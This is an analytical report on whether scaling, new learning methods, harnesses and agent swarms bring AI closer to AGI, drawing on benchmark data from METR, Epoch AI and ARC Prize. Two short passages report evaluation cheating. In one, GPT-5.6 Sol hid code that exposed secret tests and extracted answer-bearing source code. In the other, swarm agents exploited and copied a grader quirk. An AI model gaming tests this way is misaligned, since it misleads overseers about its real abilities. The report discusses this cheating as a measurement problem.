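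Current training uses so many examples partly because each one changes the weights only slightly. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière describes asking an image generator for a bicycle riding a pelican. It kept drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, while a seven-year-old girl drew the right picture at once. He concludes that better learning algorithms may be as important as more data, though one picture is weak evidence and the girl already had seven years of experience.

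François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he proposes combining neural networks with a search for short programs. Each program is a candidate rule, and each example eliminates the rules that do not fit it. If a million rules are equally plausible at the start and each example eliminates nine-tenths of those left, six examples leave about one. Searching so many programs is difficult, so Chollet wants to use neural networks to guide the search.

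In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested program search without a neural network. Their system looks for the programs that best compress the examples it has seen. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 each. That score is low by late 2026 standards, but it was about as good as the best contest entries of 2025, and the system was over 5,000 times cheaper. Combining it with the previous year's winning neural system gave 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. This result supports a hybrid, and Case and Danger do not want to abandon neural networks.

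### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids for years. In symbolic reasoning, a program applies explicit rules to variables. The rule for adding *x* and *y* works for numbers of any length, whereas a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on sums longer than those it has seen. Melanie Mitchell gives Scienceline an everyday example of weak abstraction in which Tesla drivers found that their cars kept braking at a billboard showing a police officer holding up a stop sign, though a person would see at once that the pictured sign did not mean stop.

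In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that the OpenAI product built and manipulated symbolic models of the games it played. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks. He also noted that outsiders do not know how the system works, which makes it hard to say whose view the result supports. If OpenAI built in special machinery for symbols, Marcus was right that networks needed it. If the ability came from ordinary training at a larger scale, he was right that symbolic models matter but wrong to think scaling could not produce them.

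In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. That test is harsh, because no mathematician had proved the hypothesis alone either. Marcus's better argument is that the method may not carry over far to other fields. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have no such checker. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else.

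### An evolution or a new paradigm

Genewein and colleagues report a broad consensus that today's frozen models are not enough for human-level AGI, though they cite no survey for it. Many who share this view do not share the critics' pessimism, because they expect to add what is missing to existing systems. Such additions, which Genewein and colleagues call *evolutions* of the paradigm, include working memory, much longer contexts, continual learning and training for sound decisions in interactive settings. Some of these additions will be necessary, and large research communities are already working on them with frontier models.

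A *paradigm shift* would be a more dramatic change, such as an entirely new architecture or a new way of optimising weights. They mention several possibilities, including hardware that imitates neurons and the use of reinforcement learning from the start instead of text prediction. They expect a shift mainly if evolution of the current methods reaches a limit, and consider its timing almost impossible to predict.

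The boundary between a shift and an evolution is blurred in exactly the cases the critics care about. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models as a possible shift, but discuss the "integration (or reliable emergence)" of world models as an evolution. They class continual learning as an evolution, yet Sutton says deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In practice, it matters most whether developers can add the ability to an existing model. If they can, it might arrive within a product cycle. Javed's version would require training a new frontier model with methods nobody has tried at that scale.

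### Possible substitutes

Developers may not need to eliminate forgetting if they can work around it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a blog post on the field's history, argues that researchers exaggerated the problem because they studied small networks. In wider networks, updates for different tasks interfere less. Developers already train a model on web text, then on selected examples, then by reinforcement learning, and the later stages do not erase what it learned in the earlier ones. Even when performance on an old task falls, the network often retains the knowledge, and retraining only the output layers can recover it.

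An agent can retain new information by writing notes, searching its past work or using a long context. An employee who reads and writes 10,000 words a day uses about 13,000 tokens. At that rate, the million-token context that Dario Amodei puts his hopes in would fill up in about 75 working days. Notes last longer, but some skills are hard to write down. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, and a note telling them to do that would not teach them how.

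Retraining can turn notes into something closer to skill. In context distillation, a model answers questions using its notes, and developers then train it to give the same answers without them. The coding company Cursor collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model in batches. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient because one user cannot teach a personal copy. The start-up behind Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* is trying to solve this problem by training a team's knowledge into the weights of its own model.

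These substitutes work better for facts than for learning that builds on itself. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. According to the blog post, this is the weakest point of current language models. The post leaves open whether notes, retrieval and distillation together will fix it or whether something more fundamental must change. It adds that an AI may not need continual learning to reach a particular goal, such as a new mathematical insight. An AI researcher that learned slowly could still be useful if it compensated by working fast and making many attempts in parallel.

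### What would change the critics' minds

Sutton and LeCun have been more definite about what is missing than about what would prove them wrong, though their arguments imply some tests. An agent that discovered its own abstractions and planned with them would have what Javed says no system has, and a language model that could run a household robot in an unfamiliar home would be hard for LeCun to explain. Chollet has said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

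Marcus has put money on his view. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of the following ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
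4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries on the same terms.
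10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At those odds Brundage would have to be at least 91 per cent confident to expect to come out ahead. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to the tasks is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems.

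Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. On the day Astra launched, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had solved any of them. The tenth task now looks achievable because Claude Fable 5.2 has formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the agreed test requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

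Marcus would have a strong reason to change his mind if he lost the bet, but winning it would be weak evidence that AGI was still far off. A system that failed at the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries could complete at most seven tasks, so Marcus would win even if the system could do everything that most adults can.

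## Does more compute still bring broader ability?

Supporters and critics of scaling agree that models improve when developers use more compute, but they disagree about how broadly. If scaling produces general ability, models should also get better at work that developers never trained them for and that no program can grade. If the critics are right, the gains should be largest in mathematics, programming and other fields where answers are easy to check. By late 2026, there was plenty of evidence about these fields but much less about others.

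### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 per cent. Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

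probability that model i answers question j correctly = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the real scores.

Suppose a is always 1 and an old test has difficulty 0. Model A gets half of it right, so its ability is 0. Model B gets 73 per cent, so its ability is 1. Model B also takes a newer test and gets 27 per cent, so the newer test must have difficulty 2. Model C takes only the newer test and gets half of it right, so its ability is 2. The method places C two units above A, although they never took the same test.

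Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales every other score to those two. The points have no meaning outside the scale, and a rise from 150 to 160 may matter more or less in practice than one from 130 to 140.

Epoch AI finds that the leading score on the index rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, it has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted the trend for reasoning models to those released up to June 2026. Extending it to 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a score of about 165. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166, so progress on the index had not noticeably slowed or sped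 up by then.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the change of pace was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a definite date. It then used each curve to predict results left out of the fit, mainly those of the following six months, and repeated the process after adding another data point. It did this for the ECI, the mathematics index, a measure of task length from the evaluation group METR, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

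Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best predicted the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions, whereas they have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, which make up most of the other three measures. That is what the critics would expect. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

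### Why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly

The ECI's steady climb would have surprised some researchers a few years ago. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models lacked and larger ones had. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted these abilities. If ability really grew this way, it would be hard to predict what the next increase in scale would bring, if anything.

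Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns a mark only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves about 11 per cent of such problems (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 95 per cent per step, it solves about 60 per cent. An increase of less than a fifth in accuracy per step therefore raises the score more than fivefold. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, they found smooth improvement where others had seen jumps.

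All-or-nothing scores are still often appropriate, because one false step invalidates a proof. Smooth progress can therefore have sudden practical effects. It can also very quickly increase the length of the jobs a model can finish. A model that fails at one step in 100 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. Halving the failure rate to one step in 200 raises that to about 138 steps.

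### How long a task a model can complete

METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and finds the lengths at which that chance is 50 and 80 per cent.

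The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. For a model that fails at one step in 100, it would be 22 steps instead of 69. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. It does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR put the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50 per cent. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

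In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. Its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026), which raises annual growth from about tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones.

Since May 2026 METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, few of which are that long. The 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models of late 2026 probably exceed that limit, so the set cannot give a firm figure for them. Their 80 per cent horizons are shorter and may still be below 16 hours, but they depend on the same fitted curve.

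Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

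The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. One possible bias remains, because METR may have given the harder tasks to better programmers, which could change the doubling time too.

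Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is mildly encouraging for anyone extrapolating the trend, since the recent gains have come in the harder range.

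Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the use of METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. Its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic grading. The people it times are new to each task, like freelancers in their first week, so an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day's work by someone who knows the company. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

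### Results in mathematics

AI has improved at least as fast in mathematics as in any other field. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. With scores that high, researchers can no longer use the tier to distinguish between strong models.

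Even hard exam problems have known answers, so a sceptic can suspect that something similar was in the training data. Open problems avoid this objection. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude's help, as Marcus reported in November 2026. Genewein and colleagues list others, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an external force, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Claude and an OpenAI model have also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size.

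Memorisation cannot explain these results, because there were no solutions to memorise. The results are also good evidence that more compute deepens ability, since Genewein and colleagues describe work of this kind as possible only with a great deal of compute. They are weaker evidence that it broadens ability, because most subjects have nothing like a proof checker. The same model's programming has not kept pace with its mathematics, even though a program can also grade that work. Lee reports that on Epoch AI's separate indices, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

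### Whether scores rise together

The ECI gives each model one number, which makes sense only if a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Gary Lupyan's doubts about intelligence tests raised the same question. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined it using scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to 2025, though 58 per cent of the scores were missing.

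Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that best accounts for the differences between models. If the same models always did best, this one factor would explain nearly 100 per cent of the variance. In human test results, the equivalent factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent. He divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

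| Period | Models with all four scores | Variance that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the single factor of general ability was strongest when every laboratory was scaling in the same way, and that it split when reasoning models arrived. Those models excelled at long searches for an answer, while others remained good at broad recall. He concludes that AI is developing along more and more separate dimensions rather than converging on one general ability.

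The last row cannot support that conclusion. With only four models, four unrelated tests would by chance produce a leading factor that explains around 60 per cent of the variance on average. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation also weakens the correlations between tests, even if the underlying abilities remain correlated, because once most models score above 90 per cent on a test, the small remaining differences are partly noise.

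When Krakauer pooled the 22 models from all periods, one factor explained 93 per cent of the variance in their scores, partly because newer models are better at everything. After he removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 81 per cent, so models that were ahead of their time on one test were usually ahead on the others. This supports the idea that abilities improve together. But all the benchmarks have definite right answers, so the correlations among them cannot show whether judgement or originality improves at the same rate.

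### Work without an answer key

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), deals with work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others are open-ended. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments, less well than people did.

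Performance on such tasks has nevertheless improved. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, after rating the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement may therefore be improving, but more slowly than coding or from a lower starting point. Two verbal ratings do not establish a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure.

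Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

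GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. The benchmarks behind the index do not measure well what separates the two models on the employee standard.

Epoch AI's standard is demanding, though. Its staff are specialists who know what their readers want, and most adults would also fail to write a publishable analysis of a data centre. The result is strong evidence against the claim that these models can replace expert researchers, but weaker evidence that they fall short of AGI as defined by the median person's abilities.

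OpenAI has found a similar gap, according to Newsroom America. Its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, the horizons forecasters derive from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples mean little, because the benchmark figures are extrapolations and the companies' tasks differ in kind from METR's, but the gap is too large to blame on rounding or a few faulty tasks. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

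### Which kind of compute brings the gains

Larger training runs alone cannot explain why the ECI began to rise faster in 2024, because training compute was already growing about fivefold a year before then. But developers also changed how they used compute. Within a few months, they increased reinforcement learning, taught models to reason at length and used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

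Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data provide a little evidence on whether more compute still brings broader ability. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as V3. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model in July 2025, and only one of them reasoned at length. OpenAI's "Pro" versions spend more compute on each answer than the standard ones.

| Standard version | ECI | Version with more reasoning | ECI | Difference |
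|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.0 |

R1's 6.6-point advantage is more than a year's progress at the old rate, and DeepSeek achieved it without a new pretraining run. The gain came from reinforcement learning and longer answers together. Extra compute per answer seems to add less once a model can reason. The Pro versions' lead equals six weeks to three months of progress at the current rate, and the margins of error overlap. Pretraining may still matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen steps that a model sometimes takes already.

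Progress may also slow. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 per cent of its training compute gets a fiftyfold increase in reinforcement learning compute on top of the growth in its total budget, but can do so only once. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have already caught up with pretraining. If this one-off expansion produced most of the acceleration, the ECI's growth should soon fall below 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI still reported in early November 2026. Some of the current pace may not come from compute at all. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates AI's own research work probably caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

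A developer could answer the main question with a controlled experiment, training several copies of a model that differed only in how much reinforcement learning they received in mathematics and code. Outsiders would choose tasks in fields outside that training, such as planning a museum exhibition or reviewing a disputed medical literature. Experts would grade the results without knowing which came from people and which from each copy. If ten times the training raised these grades as well as the coding scores, Amodei would have good evidence that skills carry over to work that no program can grade. If the grades stayed flat, the critics would be right about reinforcement learning, and the developer could repeat the experiment for pretraining and for compute per answer.

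Outside researchers cannot vary a frontier model's training, but they can give the same private tasks to each new model. Epoch AI could do this with tasks from its own work. If grades rose steadily over several generations, compute and the changes that accompany it would be bringing broader ability, even if nobody could tell which factor was responsible. The November results alone cannot establish a trend because they show performance at only one point in time.

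## Can combined systems do what their parts cannot?

Like more compute, better integration can improve an AI system. Their effects are hard to separate because adding memory, tools or more agents usually adds compute too. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear case of improvement from integration, because a change in the software around the model raised the score and lowered the cost.

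### One model, two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player depends heavily on what it remembers from earlier moves. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on its earlier work.

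| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

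The adapter cost less to run at every setting, so extra compute cannot explain the gap. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished 3.66 times as fast. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from access to the earlier conversation.

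Astra's weights were the same on both harnesses, and nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it contains information about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. This counts against the sceptical reading in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra could not reliably remember the rules on the standard harness, where it kept only brief notes from its earlier work. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage even under those conditions. That is a fair test of whether a model can decide what is worth remembering, although the people who set the human baseline kept their memories from one move to the next.

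The effect also appears in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solves all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79 per cent. Newer models seem to need less help from the harness, so future models may be able to do alone some of what integration adds today.

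ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such tools.

### How errors accumulate

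An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step job only 36 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If a checker corrects four out of every five errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the agent and checker together complete the job 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

If each check uses as much compute as the step it checks, the checked run uses about as much as two unchecked runs. The chance that at least one of two unchecked runs succeeds is only 59 per cent, so checking is the better use of compute in this case.

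A checker must also avoid spoiling correct steps. If it spoiled about 4 per cent of them, it would cancel nearly all of its benefit. It may also miss the same kinds of errors as the agent, especially if it is another copy of the same model. If it could not detect half of the errors and caught four-fifths of the rest, the job would succeed 54 per cent of the time instead of 82.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central coordinator, agents that communicate directly, and a hybrid. It tested three families of models and gave each arrangement the same tools. Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) reports that independent agents amplified errors up to 17.2 times, while teams with central checking still amplified them about 4.4 times.

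### Teams against single agents

The same research found no general advantage for teams. Huxiu reports that teams performed 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on some tasks and 70 per cent worse on others, depending on whether the task offered independent and useful lines of work. A team was much less likely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This makes sense because a strong agent leaves fewer failures to correct, while a team still has to coordinate.

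A team might still be worthwhile if its members know different things. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested this with a classic experiment on human groups. Four agents had to reach a decision. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. It is as if four buyers all knew that a supplier was cheap, but only one knew that its factory had failed a safety inspection.

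After discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs. Only teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much better, at about 85 per cent, and Azhar and Warren could not explain why. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. These results are a problem for the patchwork AGI hypothesis, whose best argument is that different firms' agents hold private knowledge no single model can absorb. A network gains nothing from that knowledge if its agents ignore whichever one has it. Mythos 5's score suggests that this weakness can be overcome.

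Liao and colleagues blamed the failures of multi-agent systems on badly designed connections. Bakker (2026) tested one aspect of this claim in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* by giving 32 coding agents a hard optimisation problem and changing only which agents could see one another's attempts and scores. When every agent could see all the others' work, they copied the best program so far, although its lead was small. More than half of them converged on versions of one program about twice as fast as in a sparse network, where each agent saw the work of three or six others.

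After the fully visible swarms stalled, the sparse ones improved 5 to 16 times more on a test the agents had not seen. Copying also spread cheating. In all four fully visible runs, one agent exploited quirks in the grader it could see, nearly every other agent copied it, and over 90 per cent of the late gains disappeared on the unseen test. Sparse networks stopped this in 12 of 13 runs. Each arrangement had only three or four runs, and Bakker did not compare the swarms with one agent given 32 times the budget. But the swarms had the same number of agents and the same kind of model, so swarm size cannot explain the difference.

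It is hard to test whether diversity among agents helps. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) compared five agents with different roles and information with five identical ones. Over 4,130 forecasts, the diverse team had the lower error, 0.0225 against 0.0275 on the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. This difference does not show that diversity helped, because Jozefiak had set a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15, and a constant forecast did as well as either team. If an event happens 2 per cent of the time, always forecasting 2 per cent will score about 0.02 without any skill.

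*Holos* relies on diversity at a much larger scale. Its software combines a role, a quality and a task, such as a privacy-focused senior analyst who produces charts for financial reports, and writes several detailed profiles for each combination. The profiles stay in a database until a job needs one, so the system can store millions of them using few resources. The software then assigns the agent a language model, which can be anything from a small model to a frontier one, and tools from a collection of more than 8,000 servers. A market-based orchestrator distributes the work.

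The tools and the different models could give these agents complementary abilities. The profiles probably contribute less, because calling an agent an analyst does not give it an analyst's knowledge. A good control for Holos would be a single frontier model with access to the same 8,000 servers.

### Speed and total cost

Even if a team is no more capable than one agent, it may finish sooner. In *Swarm Scaling*, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats a swarm of agents as another way to use test-time compute. In his example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times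 as many tokens.

N agents do the work of N^λ agents, where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use the same parameter to model researchers who get in one another's way. To do the same work as a single agent, N agents take 1/N^λ of the time and use N^(1−λ) times the tokens.

| Agents | Time if λ = 0.5 | Tokens if λ = 0.5 | Time if λ = 0.7 | Tokens if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 times | 1/2.6 | 1.5 times |
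| 100 | 1/10 | 10 times | 1/25 | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 1/100 | 100 times | 1/630 | 16 times |

The last row is a long extrapolation, and many jobs have a limit that this formula leaves out. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies a 1967 result by the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If a share s of a job consists of steps that must be done one after another, no number of workers can speed it up by more than a factor of 1/s. With s = 5 per cent, 100 agents could finish about 17 times as fast as one, and a million could finish slightly less than 20 times as fast.

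How the steps of a job depend on each other matters as much as the job's size. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates jobs as networks of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. If 500 contracts need reading, 500 agents can start at once. If a job is a chain of twenty steps, each dependent on the one before, only one of twenty agents can work at a time. Chai scores a swarm both by the share of steps it finishes and by the single best result it finds, and a swarm can finish many steps quickly without finding an exceptional result.

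### Naam's case against swarms

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, assume far larger gains. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

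Both sides could be right about different problems. If each attempt independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the crucial idea, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of finding it and 5,000 have a 99 per cent chance. If the model cannot produce the idea at all, no number of attempts will find it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same attempts, so the real gain from more attempts will usually be smaller than in this calculation.

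Naam admits that the experimental data are thin and that better ways of dividing problems could change the picture. His charts extrapolate the measured curves to a billion agents, and that extrapolation is much weaker evidence than the measurements. Ord was less comfortable about the risk of an intelligence explosion, having hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made one less likely. Ord's figures don't refute Naam, though, because they compare the resources needed to reach the same performance and don't show that a swarm can solve problems a single agent never could.

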